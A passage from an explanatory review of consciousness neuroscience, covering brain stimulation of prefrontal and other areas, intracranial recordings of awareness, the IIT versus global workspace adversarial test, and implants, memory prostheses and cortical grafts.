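Another reply is that other tissue can take over the function of a damaged or disturbed area. Michel points out that people with the most extensive prefrontal damage often die or cannot take part in tests. Those who can take part tend to have smaller injuries, and researchers often test them long after the injury, when the brain has had time to adapt.

This considerably weakens the evidence from injuries, though Patient A's operation was unusually extensive. It weakens the evidence from stimulation less, because the brain can hardly reorganise itself during a two-second pulse. Only a backup that was already working could hide the effect. Such a backup may well exist, because a session disturbs one small place at a time and leaves the rest of the prefrontal cortex working normally, including the matching area in the other hemisphere. Doctors could test this by disturbing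 many sites on both sides at once, but the risk of setting off a seizure would limit how far they could go.

Michel has another objection to using patients' reports against prefrontal theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, the mechanism that makes a sight conscious also makes it available for report. If a patient with frontal damage reports seeing red, that is evidence that the mechanism still works. Michel concludes that such reports cannot count against the theory, even in principle.

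The objection is a better defense of the theory's account of what the mechanism does than of a claim about where the mechanism is. If people still report normal experiences after losing a piece of tissue, that tissue was not essential to the mechanism when they were tested. Each such case narrows down where an essential part could be.

#### The exceptions

Stimulating some parts of the prefrontal cortex does change what patients experience. Raccah and colleagues describe a study of 22 patients in which researchers stimulated 172 sites in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. About 17 per cent of the sites produced an effect. Patients reported smells, tastes and feelings in the body, often pleasant or unpleasant, and sometimes an emotion such as sadness without any sensation. None reported a change in vision.

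Stimulating the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, can also evoke feelings. Two patients felt strongly determined to get through some approaching difficulty. One compared it to driving into a storm and wanting to "push harder". In other patients, stimulation there has caused fear or an urge to laugh. In a study of both regions, stronger current made the feelings more intense, so they are less likely to have been coincidental.

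So the prefrontal cortex does have some influence on experience. But these exceptions give little support to theories that require it for seeing, because the effects were mostly new smells, bodily feelings and emotions. They fit at least as well with Malach's view, in *The role of Prefrontal cortex in conscious perception*, that each area of the cortex underlies its own kind of experience, and that the prefrontal cortex contributes to experiences such as thinking and introspection rather than to experience in general. Raccah and colleagues add that the emotional effects may support higher-order theories of emotion in particular.

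#### Silence at the back of the brain

Like the prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface towards the back of the brain, rarely produces effects when stimulated, as Raccah and colleagues acknowledge. The default network, which has the lowest response rate in the atlas, includes areas at both the front and the back. If a low response rate alone ruled an area out, it would also rule out areas that some researchers include in the posterior "hot zone".

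Stimulating a silent area can also have effects that people would not report when asked what they notice. For example, *Transient frontopolar cortex stimulation induces prolonged disruption to counterfactual processing* reports that current applied to the frontal pole impaired adaptation when a task's rule changed. Raccah and colleagues accept that their evidence cannot settle the dispute, but they call it a challenge to prefrontal theories.

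The evidence makes it unlikely that the lateral prefrontal cortex contains a compact copy of what a person sees, organised like the maps in the visual cortex. It could still contain a scattered code or act as a switch. Recordings have not settled the matter either. *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex* found that prefrontal activity in primates reflects what they see even when they make no report, but Block replies that this activity may come from thinking that follows perception. In July 2026, *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* still found no consensus on whether the neural correlate includes prefrontal areas.

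### Effects far from the electrode

An electrode's position shows where a disturbance began, but the experience may arise somewhere else because stimulated cells send signals along their connections. *Medial temporal lobe functional connectivity predicts stimulation-induced theta power* cites studies that followed this spread in monkeys and humans. Current can also leak directly into neighbouring structures. Fox and colleagues left out smells evoked near the midline of the orbitofrontal cortex because the current might have reached the olfactory nerve.

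*Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports on one patient with electrodes in several face areas. The researchers stimulated four of these areas while measuring the brain's response to faces. Each time, the response fell in distant face areas, including some in the other hemisphere. The effects spread both from front to back and from back to front.

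When a patient sees a face distort, the change could therefore arise at the electrode, in another face area or through the interaction between them. Current distorts faces when applied on the right but not on the left, which narrows the possibilities a little. If any disturbance of the face network were enough, both sides should have the effect.

Remote effects may also explain the rare visions evoked by stimulating the prefrontal cortex. The church and the castle resemble the dreamlike scenes that some patients report during stimulation of the temporal lobe, which has many connections to the prefrontal cortex. Malach suggests that the current may have spread into nerve fibres. In that case, these visions would be poor evidence that the prefrontal cortex produces visual experience.

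The same caution applies to some of the evidence for the opposing view. Michel cites operations in which stimulating fibre bundles that connect the front and back of the brain caused neglect, a condition in which people fail to respond to things on one side. One patient showed this by misjudging the middle of a line. Michel thinks these cases support a prefrontal role because one of the bundles ends in the lateral prefrontal cortex. But current in a bundle can disturb the areas at both ends, and neglect may reflect a loss of attention rather than of experience.

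Spread can also make a site seem silent. *Functional control of electrophysiological network architecture using direct neurostimulation in humans* set out to test, in 94 patients, the hypothesis that the effect of stimulating a highly connected area may disperse across many others and quickly fade, while in a less connected area it would stay concentrated. Fox and colleagues offer this as one reason why the frontoparietal and default networks respond less often. If they are right, the atlas partly maps how well each area concentrates a disturbance, and a silent area might be important because it has so many connections.

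Researchers can measure how activity spreads from a stimulated site. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* reports stimulation at 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and the neighbouring precuneus in 63 people. The team asked what each person felt, and in 28 of them also sent single pulses through the same sites to find out which other areas responded. This gives a list of places where a feeling might arise. To choose between them, researchers would have to suppress activity in one place and check whether the feeling still occurs. They did this for phosphenes, the flashes of light evoked by a magnetic pulse over visual area V5, and found that a second pulse over early visual cortex abolished them.

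### Stimulation that changes whether someone is conscious

Current can also affect whether a person is conscious at all. Since 1949, researchers have restored waking brain activity and behaviour in anaesthetised animals by stimulating the brainstem, the thalamus and other parts of the arousal system.

The best-known human case is a 38-year-old man whom Nicholas Schiff and colleagues described in 2007. A head injury had left him in a minimally conscious state for six years, meaning he showed definite but unreliable signs of awareness. Surgeons placed electrodes in the central thalamus on both sides of his brain. With the current on, he responded more consistently, controlled his limbs better and could eat by mouth. The researchers compared periods with the current on and off, and the people assessing him did not know which was which, so expectations are unlikely to explain the improvement.

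The man was already conscious to some degree, so the current did not make an unconscious person conscious. It is also hard to tell how much it changed his experience and how much it changed his ability to act. Boly and colleagues describe people with damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes who follow a doctor with their eyes but obey no commands. Those who recover typically say they were conscious but had no motivation to respond. Stimulation that restores only motivation or movement could therefore be mistaken for stimulation that restores consciousness.

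Boly and colleagues think that stimulation below the cortex probably works indirectly, by making the areas responsible for experience easier to activate. That would make the central thalamus an enabling condition, like the brainstem. But its role may be more specific. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* cites recordings suggesting that the intralaminar thalamus, part of the central thalamus, drives activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex during perception. This agrees with global neuronal workspace theory but does not show that either area is part of the experience.

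Manipulating the prefrontal cortex can also reverse anaesthesia in rats. Michel cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers altered signalling by acetylcholine, a chemical involved in arousal. The rats woke when the researchers did this in the prefrontal cortex, but not when they did it at two sites in the parietal cortex. This is good evidence that the prefrontal cortex can influence wakefulness. Raccah and colleagues accept in general that it might, but they distinguish controlling arousal from contributing to what a person sees or feels. The rats' recovery could reflect either role.

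The claustrum, a thin sheet of cells deep in each hemisphere, has attracted attention because of its many connections to the cortex. In 2005 Crick and Koch suggested that it might bind different parts of an experience together. In 2014 Mohamad Koubeissi and colleagues described a woman with epilepsy who stopped reading, stared ahead and did not respond when current passed through an electrode beside her left claustrum. She recovered as soon as the current stopped and remembered nothing of the episode.

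Someone can be conscious without responding, and can forget an experience soon after having it, so the woman's unresponsiveness doesn't prove that she lost consciousness, though some news reports called this an off switch for consciousness. The electrode was close to the insula, another area of cortex, and the current changed activity across frontal and parietal areas. In 2019 Stephan Bickel and Josef Parvizi reported stimulating the claustrum in five other patients, some on both sides, and none lost consciousness. The first woman's response may have depended on the exact position of her electrode, the strength of the current or something unusual about her brain.

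## What implanted electrodes record when people become aware of something

Researchers can record from an epilepsy patient's electrodes, rather than send current through them, while the patient has an ordinary experience such as noticing a faint picture. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reviews 37 articles from 2001 to 2025, most of them about vision. These studies link awareness to activity in the higher visual areas, the parietal and prefrontal cortex and the thalamus. Few of the experiments can separate the activity that is part of the experience from the rest.

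### The contrast method

Most of these experiments compare trials in which people notice a stimulus with trials in which they miss it. The stimulus is often so faint that people notice it about half the time. Researchers can also hide a picture by showing another one straight after it (masking), or show each eye a different picture, which makes people alternate between seeing one and seeing the other.

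In masking experiments, researchers have often changed the timing of the mask to make a picture visible on some trials and invisible on others. The brain's response may then differ between the two kinds of trial because the display differs, regardless of what the person experiences. Faint stimuli avoid this problem because the display can stay the same whether or not the person sees the stimulus.

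Electrodes on the scalp can follow brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but signals from many areas reach them mixed together and blurred by the skull. Functional MRI shows more clearly where activity occurs but is too slow to show the order of events. An implanted contact records from a few millimetres of tissue, with timing similar to that of scalp electrodes and a signal 10 to 100 times clearer. It also picks up high-gamma activity, a fast signal that usually grows when nearby neurons fire more. Finer wires can record single neurons.

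This sensitivity matters most when an experiment finds no effect. If a scan shows no difference in the prefrontal cortex between seen and missed pictures, the difference may have been too small to detect. That explanation is less plausible if an electrode in the right place also records no difference.

Researchers rarely get to choose where the electrodes go, because doctors place them for medical reasons. Coverage therefore differs from patient to patient and often leaves out much of the occipital and parietal cortex. Epilepsy can also alter the signals. A result is more convincing if it appears in several patients whose seizures start in different areas.

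### Activity in the visual cortex

The brain's first response to a picture is much the same whether or not the person sees it. The review describes an experiment with masked words in ten patients. The occipital and temporal lobes responded early to both visible and invisible words, and the response to visible words was stronger only after about 200 milliseconds. In another experiment, with 11 patients, activity in higher visual areas rose sharply from about 150 milliseconds if the patient recognised the picture. These areas included the fusiform gyrus, which contains the face area.

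This later activity could be part of seeing or a step leading to it. In 2012, Aru and colleagues tried to find out which by making degraded pictures easier to see, either by improving the picture itself or by showing the patient a clear version first. Patients reported seeing more with both methods. If high-gamma activity in the higher visual areas were part of the experience, both methods should have increased it. Improving the picture increased it at six of seven recording sites, but showing a clear version first increased it at none.

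Aru and colleagues concluded that these areas are not part of the neural correlate. But a patient who already knows what a picture shows may be more willing to report seeing it without seeing it any better, and the result would then be weak evidence about experience. Seven sites is also a very small sample. In a later experiment with five patients, high-gamma activity in the fusiform gyrus corresponded more closely to the patients' ratings of how clearly they saw a face than to the strength of the image. The higher visual cortex therefore remains a good candidate for part of the correlate, at least for faces.

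The candidate areas differ for other senses. In 30 patients who received weak electrical pulses to a nerve in the arm, activity in the parietal operculum, part of the parietal lobe, best distinguished felt pulses from unfelt ones. In 31 patients who listened for faint sounds, activity stayed mostly in the auditory cortex when they missed a sound but also reached frontal, insular and occipital areas when they heard one. Global neuronal workspace theory predicts this spread, but the patients had to report the sounds, so some of it may reflect preparing an answer.

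### Single neurons

Most recordings of single neurons during such tasks come from the medial (inner) temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Some neurons there respond to one particular picture or category of pictures. In 2002 Kreiman and colleagues tested such neurons in 14 patients. While a patient looked at a picture, the researchers suddenly showed a different one to one eye. The patient then stopped seeing the first picture, although it was still in front of the other eye. The neurons responded to their particular picture or category when the patient saw it, but not when it was hidden in this way.

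These neurons may register what a person has seen so that the person can remember it, rather than take part in seeing the picture. When surgeons removed much of this region from both sides of the patient Henry Molaison's brain, he developed profound amnesia but did not go blind.

Later work found that these neurons can also respond without awareness. Reber and colleagues (2017) showed 21 patients rapid sequences of pictures. People often miss a picture in such a sequence if it comes soon after one they are looking for. Many neurons still responded to the missed pictures, though later and less reliably, and the responses were weaker towards the front of the medial temporal lobe.

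Timing gives another reason for caution. In an experiment with nine patients who saw a different picture with each eye, medial temporal neurons began to favour the picture that was about to appear more than a second before the patient pressed a button to report the switch. Neurons in two frontal areas, the anterior cingulate cortex and the pre-supplementary motor area, did so even earlier. People rarely take that long to press a button, so at least some of this activity probably came before the new experience. The frontal neurons may have helped determine which picture the person would see. If so, they were a cause of the switch rather than part of seeing either picture.

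The evidence from the posterior parietal cortex is limited to one person. Pereira and colleagues (2021) used a microelectrode array to record from neurons there while the participant tried to detect very weak vibrations. Some neurons fired more when the participant felt a vibration than when the participant missed one of the same kind. The activity also tracked the build-up of evidence for a vibration and the participant's confidence. In this experiment and a later one on the prefrontal cortex, activity linked to awareness began from 200 to more than 500 milliseconds after the stimulus.

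The team then delivered vibrations of different strengths without asking the person to respond. The neurons still responded more to stronger vibrations, so their activity was not just preparation for a report. But stronger vibrations could also increase the neurons' activity without making the person more aware, and nobody knows whether other people's neurons would behave the same way.

### The prefrontal cortex and the thalamus

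The prefrontal cortex also helps plan the movements people use to report whether they saw a stimulus. In *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex*, Fang, Dang and colleagues (2023) therefore designed a task that prevents people from planning their answer until after they have seen or missed it.

A small striped patch appeared for 50 milliseconds to one side of a fixation point. After another 600 milliseconds the point turned red or green. A patient who had seen the patch had to look right if the point was green and left if it was red. A patient who had not seen it had to do the opposite. Both answers required an eye movement, and the patient could not know which way to look until the colour appeared.

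Six patients did the task with electrodes at 901 sites, 245 of them in the prefrontal cortex. At 89 of the prefrontal sites, the voltage differed between seen and missed patches of similar contrast, typically from 200 to 300 milliseconds after the patch appeared. The earliest differences were in the middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex, and they did not start clearly later than those farther back in the brain.

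This is good evidence that the prefrontal activity does not come from planning an eye movement. It could still come from deciding "yes, I saw it" and remembering that decision until the colour appeared. The patients also moved their eyes about 200 milliseconds sooner when they had seen the patch, so the two kinds of trial were not perfectly matched. Voltage differences were about as common in the prefrontal cortex as elsewhere, appearing at about 36 per cent of sites in both.

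In 2025 the same group published recordings from the thalamus and prefrontal cortex of five men during a similar task. The men had electrodes implanted to treat severe headaches. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified*, activity in the intralaminar and medial nuclei of the thalamus differed between seen and missed patches earlier and more strongly than activity in the ventral nuclei or the prefrontal cortex. Dolan (2025) reports in *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness* that this activity began about 200 milliseconds after the patch appeared.

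Because these nuclei also seemed to drive activity in the prefrontal cortex, the researchers propose that the nuclei act as a gate that controls what reaches awareness. The researchers inferred the direction of influence from the timing of slow rhythms and did not test it by switching the nuclei off. However, *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation* reports that stimulating the middle of the thalamus can change what people experience.

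A brain area that controls what reaches consciousness need not be part of the conscious experience itself. Dolan adds that on trials when the men saw the patch, the thalamic nuclei were already more synchronised before it appeared. *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex* reports, similarly, that the phase of slow rhythms in both areas predicted how well six other patients would detect a stimulus. Activity that precedes the stimulus cannot be the experience of it, although the same nuclei might do something different afterwards. Liad Mudrik, a neuroscientist at Tel Aviv University, told Scientific American in *Scientists Identify a Brain Structure That Filters Consciousness* that the task might have measured attention to the patch instead of conscious experience of it.

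The activity of single neurons in and near the thalamus also suggests gating. Researchers recorded from 32 patients during surgery while giving them barely noticeable vibrations. Université Grenoble Alpes reports that 23 per cent of the neurons fired differently depending on whether the patient felt the vibration. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* reports that most of those neurons were more active when the patient missed it. Extra firing when a person feels nothing can hardly be part of the feeling, but it could help keep a weak signal out of awareness.

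### Tasks without a report

People who delay their answer still have to decide on one, so some experiments don't ask about the stimulus and work out by other means whether the person saw it. One method keeps people busy with another task so that they miss the stimulus, then tells them about it and shows it again. Another uses involuntary eye reactions to separate seen from unseen stimuli, as Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022) did in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*. They also recorded a signal from the thalamus that distinguished seen faces from missed ones, but the seven patients in that recording were reporting what they saw.

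A third method varies the strength of the stimulus, assuming that people see stronger ones more often. Stockart and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the review, used it with 29 patients. The patients watched the same sequence of faint faces in three experiments. In the first, they pressed a button as soon as they saw a face. In the second, they answered after a delay. In the third, they gave no answer, and the faces had two strengths, both close to the limit of visibility.

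The team trained a computer program to distinguish seen faces from missed ones using high-gamma activity in the first experiment, then applied it to the other two experiments. When patients answered after a delay, the program worked in every region examined. When patients gave no answer, it could distinguish stronger faces from weaker ones only in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, and not in the parietal or frontal cortex. So the activity in the visual cortex does not depend on making a report, but it might still reflect the strength of the face more than the experience of seeing it.

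The negative result in the frontal cortex is harder to interpret. Patients with nothing to do may stop paying attention and miss more faces, which would weaken any signal linked to seeing. Electrodes that record large groups of cells could also miss information carried by scattered individual neurons.

Block's objection about thinking that follows perception also applies to these tasks. Someone who notices a face may think "there's another one", wonder whose it is or silently decide that they saw it, even if nobody asks. Removing the button press doesn't remove these thoughts, which would occur mostly on trials when the person saw the face. Prefrontal activity that persists without a report is therefore weak evidence that the prefrontal cortex is part of seeing. If the activity disappeared, that would be better evidence against such a role, provided the recordings were sensitive enough and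 the person still saw the stimulus.

### Testing two theories against each other

Supporters of IIT and global neuronal workspace theory agreed to a joint test, which Ferrante and colleagues published in 2025. The two sides and neutral researchers wrote down in advance what each theory predicted and which results would count against it. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan. Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

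Of the 256 participants, 34 were epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes, 120 had functional MRI, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Everyone looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. Participants watched for two targets. When these were a particular face and a particular object, for example, the letters and letter-like shapes were irrelevant to the task.

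| Issue | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity carries information about what the person sees | Mainly at the back of the cortex; adding prefrontal data does not help | In the prefrontal cortex too, whatever the task | Category in both; orientation reliably only at the back |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the picture is visible, at the back | Short bursts in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appears and when it disappears | Sustained at the back for category but not orientation; prefrontal burst only when the picture appeared |
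| Which areas synchronise | Early and higher visual areas, throughout | Higher visual areas and prefrontal cortex, briefly | Neither prediction confirmed by the planned measure |

A program could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using recordings from electrodes implanted at the back of the cortex, and it could do so for about as long as the picture lasted. With prefrontal recordings, its accuracy was about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and it could tell them apart for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The prefrontal recordings did not reliably show which way a face was turned, although participants could plainly see it.

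Workspace theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appears and another when it gives way to a blank screen, because the person's experience changes both times and the workspace should be updated. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts, which Ferrante and colleagues regard as the biggest problem for the theory. Poor sensitivity is an unlikely explanation, since many prefrontal electrodes responded when the picture appeared and electrodes in the visual cortex responded when it disappeared.

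IIT's most serious failure was the lack of sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex, because the theory requires areas there to influence one another as well as be active. But only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and IIT's supporters attribute the missing synchrony to this sparse coverage. An analysis with a different measure found brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the higher visual areas, as workspace theory predicts. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it is weaker evidence.

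Each side has emphasised the results that suit it. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* points out that the prefrontal cortex responded to the pictures at the predicted time, even when the pictures did not matter to the task. It also objects that participants saw every picture, so the experiment could not test the theory's main claim, about how conscious and unconscious processing differ. Koch, who supports IIT, said in Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* (2024) that two of the three tests clearly favoured the back of the brain.

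Koch's reading is reasonable as a comparison of the two theories' predictions about place, but it goes too far if it means that the back of the cortex is enough for experience. Activity that lasts as long as a picture could just be tracking the picture. High-gamma responses to sound, for example, remain largely intact in the auditory cortex during deep sleep, according to work cited in the review. Also, only 8 of 53 face-selective electrodes at the back showed the sustained activity. The workspace side's objection has some force for the same reason, but it doesn't explain why the prefrontal cortex didn't respond when the picture disappeared.

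The New York Times (2025) reports that in 2023, before the results appeared in print, 124 experts signed a letter that called IIT pseudoscience and said the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". Joel Snyder, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, argued that other theories could have produced the same predictions.

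The two theories' predictions about timing may also never have been in conflict. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* had already found lasting activity in the visual cortex and a brief prefrontal response when a picture appeared, and suggested that the two may correspond to different components of experience. For example, the visual cortex might maintain what the person sees, while the prefrontal cortex registers that something new has appeared. If so, a person could lose the sense that something new has appeared and still see it, but recordings alone cannot show whether that happens.

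Gibbons and colleagues have published a protocol for testing the two theories in monkeys and mice. In animals, researchers can choose where the electrodes go and record many single neurons, which they could not do in the human test. But the animals cannot describe what they see.

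## Brain tissue and functions that have been replaced or added so far

Recordings show which tissue is active during an experience, but not whether the person could have the experience without that tissue. Replacing the tissue would test that better. Devices have taken over work from sense organs and the nerves that link them to the brain, but nothing has yet taken over the work of a piece of human cortex, although arguments about gradually replacing a whole brain sometimes assume that researchers can nearly do this.

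### Hearing without the ear or its nerve

In a healthy ear, hair cells in the cochlea, the spiral chamber of the inner ear, turn vibrations into electrical signals. The auditory nerve carries these signals to the cochlear nucleus, a relay in the brainstem, and from there they travel through the midbrain and thalamus to the auditory cortex. A cochlear implant does the job of the hair cells. A processor splits the sound from a microphone into bands of pitch, and electrodes inside the cochlea stimulate the part of the auditory nerve that normally responds to each band. Hundreds of thousands of people hear this way, according to Tan's *Brain Computer Interfaces Are Now Giving Sight Back to the Blind*, and many can follow speech without lip-reading.

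A cochlear implant doesn't help someone whose auditory nerves don't work. This often happens in neurofibromatosis type 2, a genetic disease in which tumours grow on the nerves for hearing and balance. Surgeons can instead place a small paddle of electrodes on the cochlear nucleus. William House and William Hitselberger developed this auditory brainstem implant in the 1970s, and US regulators approved a version with several electrodes in 2000.

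*Audiologic Outcomes with Auditory Brainstem Implantation Including Successful Open Set Speech Perception* (Bennion, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 people who received an auditory brainstem implant. All 16 noticed sounds with the device on, and 14 could make out at least some pattern in speech, some with the help of lip-reading. Two did far better than the rest. One scored 57 per cent on a test of spoken sentences by sound alone, and 86 per cent when the speaker's face was visible. The other, a 34-year-old man with a working implant on each side, scored 92 per cent by sound alone. Most people with brainstem implants still rely on lip-reading, sign language or speech-recognition software.

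Voices sounded like squeals to the man when doctors first switched on his second implant. After six months of listening practice, he said they sounded more normal. His description is better evidence about his experience than his test score, which practice alone could have raised.

Brainstem implants typically give much poorer hearing than cochlear implants. In *Ten-year follow-up of auditory brainstem implants*, Veronese, Cambiaghi and colleagues (2023) say that a major reason is the small number of electrodes that produce any hearing. They add that surgeons find it hard to position the paddle. Current can also reach neighbouring tissue. One of Bennion's patients felt dizzy after wearing the processor for a long time, and another had uncomfortable sensations in the left arm. The arm sensations presumably arose because current driven by the microphone's output excited neurons that normally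 carry signals from the body.

Surgeons now also give brainstem implants to children who were born deaf, including some without auditory nerves. *Expressive Vocabulary Growth After Pediatric Auditory Brainstem Implantation in Two Cases' Spontaneous Productions* (Faes and Gillis, 2019) tracks two children with these implants. Both learned to say words, though they had smaller vocabularies than children who had used cochlear implants for the same length of time. Lip-reading may have helped them. But if children without auditory nerves do hear with these devices, the brain can support hearing without ever having received a signal through the nerve. No comparable evidence exists for cortical implants in people who have never seen.

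Hearing implants have so far replaced the auditory pathway only up to the end of the auditory nerve. The brainstem implant stimulates the cochlear nucleus but does not replace it, and every later stage has to function normally. Visual prostheses in the cortex bypass more of their pathway, including the relay in the thalamus, but they also depend on living cortex to turn the current into an experience.

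### A memory prosthesis that still needs the hippocampus

A device that replaced a region deep inside the brain would receive its input from neurons and send its output to neurons. It would have to record the signals entering the region, calculate the output the region would have produced, and deliver it to the next area. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* describes this as the way to bypass a damaged region. The research team behind it, which includes Theodore Berger, Dong Song and Robert Hampson, has concentrated on the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories.

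In the hippocampus, signals pass from area CA3 to area CA1. The team built a mathematical model that uses the recent firing of CA3 neurons to predict when CA1 neurons will fire. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics*, a 2026 review, reports that the model's predictions were accurate in eight people with epilepsy. In a trial published in 2018, the team ran the model while patients did a memory task, and stimulated each patient's hippocampus with the pattern the model predicted. The review says such patterns work better than random pulses of the same strength and frequency.

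In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested a later version meant to strengthen memories of particular kinds of things. The 14 participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus. On each trial, a patient looked at a picture, touched it, and a few seconds later picked it out from four. The pictures showed animals, buildings, plants, tools or vehicles. The team used about 150 trials per patient to work out which firing pattern went with each category, and removed whatever the categories had in common. This gave five four-second patterns for each patient.

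In a second session, the team played one of these patterns back into each patient's hippocampus as a picture appeared. Sometimes the pattern matched the picture's category, sometimes it matched a different category, and sometimes there was no stimulation. About 15 to 75 minutes later, the patients rated how familiar the pictures looked.

The gains were modest and uneven. The team compared memory with matching stimulation to memory with no stimulation for each patient and category, which gave 67 comparisons. Memory was significantly better with matching stimulation in nine and significantly worse in five. Patterns from the wrong category improved memory in seven comparisons and harmed it in nine, so the patterns were less specific than the team had hoped. Across all categories combined, matching stimulation improved memory in three patients and worsened it in four.

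The most promising results came from the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Five of them improved in at least one category, compared with none of the four patients who had normal memory and received stimulation on both sides. But each patient had only six or seven matching trials per category, and Roeder and colleagues put the statistical power of each comparison at about 10 per cent. With so few trials, the experiment would miss most real effects and probably exaggerate the ones it found.

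This device assists the hippocampus but does not replace it. The team recorded patterns from the patient's own hippocampal neurons and delivered them to the same tissue, which then had to respond and store the memory. Without a hippocampus, there would be nothing to record from or stimulate. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact and/or Brain Injury*, by some of the same researchers, states that a true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the hippocampus. He and colleagues call memory prostheses "largely exploratory".

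Even a complete artificial one would reveal little about where the experience of seeing arises, since Henry Molaison could still see after losing much of his hippocampus. An artificial hippocampus would be more relevant to the experience of remembering.

### Grafting new cortex

Surgeons have put new neurons into human brains since the 1980s, when Swedish researchers began grafting cells from the fetal midbrain into people with Parkinson's disease. The grafted cells are meant to supply dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement and that the disease depletes. Some of them survived for decades. Replacing cortex is much harder because its neurons must process detailed information and connect correctly to many other areas.

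The neuroscientist Jean Hébert wants to renew the whole neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, as a treatment for ageing. In *Progressive brain tissue replacement*, Hébert (2023) argues that much of the damage of ageing builds up outside cells, where the body cannot repair it. A surgeon would add young tissue, wait for it to take on functions, remove some old tissue and repeat the process. He estimates that six to ten operations over about 20 years could replace the entire brain, although his laboratory works only on the neocortex.

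Hébert's main evidence that a person could survive the replacement of brain tissue unchanged comes from slow-growing brain tumours. A tumour can gradually destroy an area involved in language without the person losing the ability to speak, because other parts of the cortex take over. Hébert proposes to imitate this by using light to silence old tissue, starting at one point and slowly widening the silent area. Once the tissue was completely inactive, a surgeon could remove it.

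The tumour cases show that a function can move within one person's lifetime, so a brain area that is necessary for an ability at 40 might be unnecessary at 50. But the function moves into the person's own mature cortex, which already has the right kinds of cells and connections, and nobody has shown that it would move into a graft. Normal speech is also only indirect evidence that someone's experience has stayed the same.

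No one knows how to silence the neurons safely, either. They would first need a gene that makes them sensitive to light. In *Brain Replacement*, a sympathetic review of the proposal, Sterling asks how doctors would get this gene into enough cells and deliver light through the skull without silencing too large an area.

#### The evidence from animals

Grafts in rodents can form surprisingly good connections. Quezada, Ward and colleagues, including Hébert, filled small holes in the cortex of adult mice with cells from mouse embryos (*An In Vivo Platform for Rebuilding Functional Neocortical Tissue*, 2023). Blood vessels grew in the grafts, and the new neurons sent fibres to the neighbouring cortex and often to the other hemisphere. Hébert reports that neurons in his group's visual cortex grafts responded weakly to light after four weeks and more strongly later.

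Human tissue can also become part of a rodent's brain. *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* describes experiments in which researchers put organoids, small clusters of lab-grown human brain tissue, into the cortex of newborn rats. Activity in the human neurons could influence the rats' behaviour. Transplants may be harder in adult monkeys, as Sterling describes an experiment in which organoids survived in only two of four monkeys.

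These results don't show that a graft has become a site of experience, or even that it performs the missing tissue's function. A grafted neuron may respond to light only because the animal's own neurons send it signals. A graft that affects behaviour may do so by stimulating the surrounding brain, much as an electrode does. Quezada and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no transplant had yet been shown to encode useful function for its host, which they attributed to missing cell types, abnormal structure and a poor blood supply.

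*Cerebral organoids transplantation repairs infarcted cortex and restores impaired function after stroke* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2023), published a few months later, seems to contradict this. Mice that received grafts of human organoids after a stroke regained lost abilities. However, a graft can also help by supporting the host's surviving cells rather than by taking over lost functions itself. Researchers could distinguish the two by silencing the graft after the animal recovered. If the deficit came back at once, the graft was probably performing some of the lost function.

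#### Plans for human tests

Hébert now manages FRONT, a five-year programme at ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. The agency launched it to develop grafts for people with brain damage and prepare for human trials. In ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team*, Hébert says that no existing technology can repair damaged neocortex and recover its function. The company Sophrosyne Biosciences leads the research team.

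Science Corporation, which makes the PRIMA retinal implant, is developing a brain implant that contains engineered living neurons. Tan, who heads one of its investors, says the company plans human tests by the end of 2027. The implant would add neurons to the brain rather than take over the functions of lost cortex.

### Whether experience extends into a device

Motor BCIs add to the nervous system by giving paralysed people a new way to move objects or their own muscles. Roughly 90 people had received such implants by late 2025, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* Some users feel that they themselves cause the device's movements. This feeling, called the sense of agency, might suggest that the device has become part of the system that has the experience.

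Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, studied the feeling of controlling one's own actions in a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury. He had 96 electrodes in the hand area of his left primary motor cortex, which sends movement commands to the body. A computer used signals from the electrodes to identify the hand movement he was attempting, then stimulated his forearm muscles to produce it. He couldn't see his real hand, but watched a virtual one on a screen in front of it.

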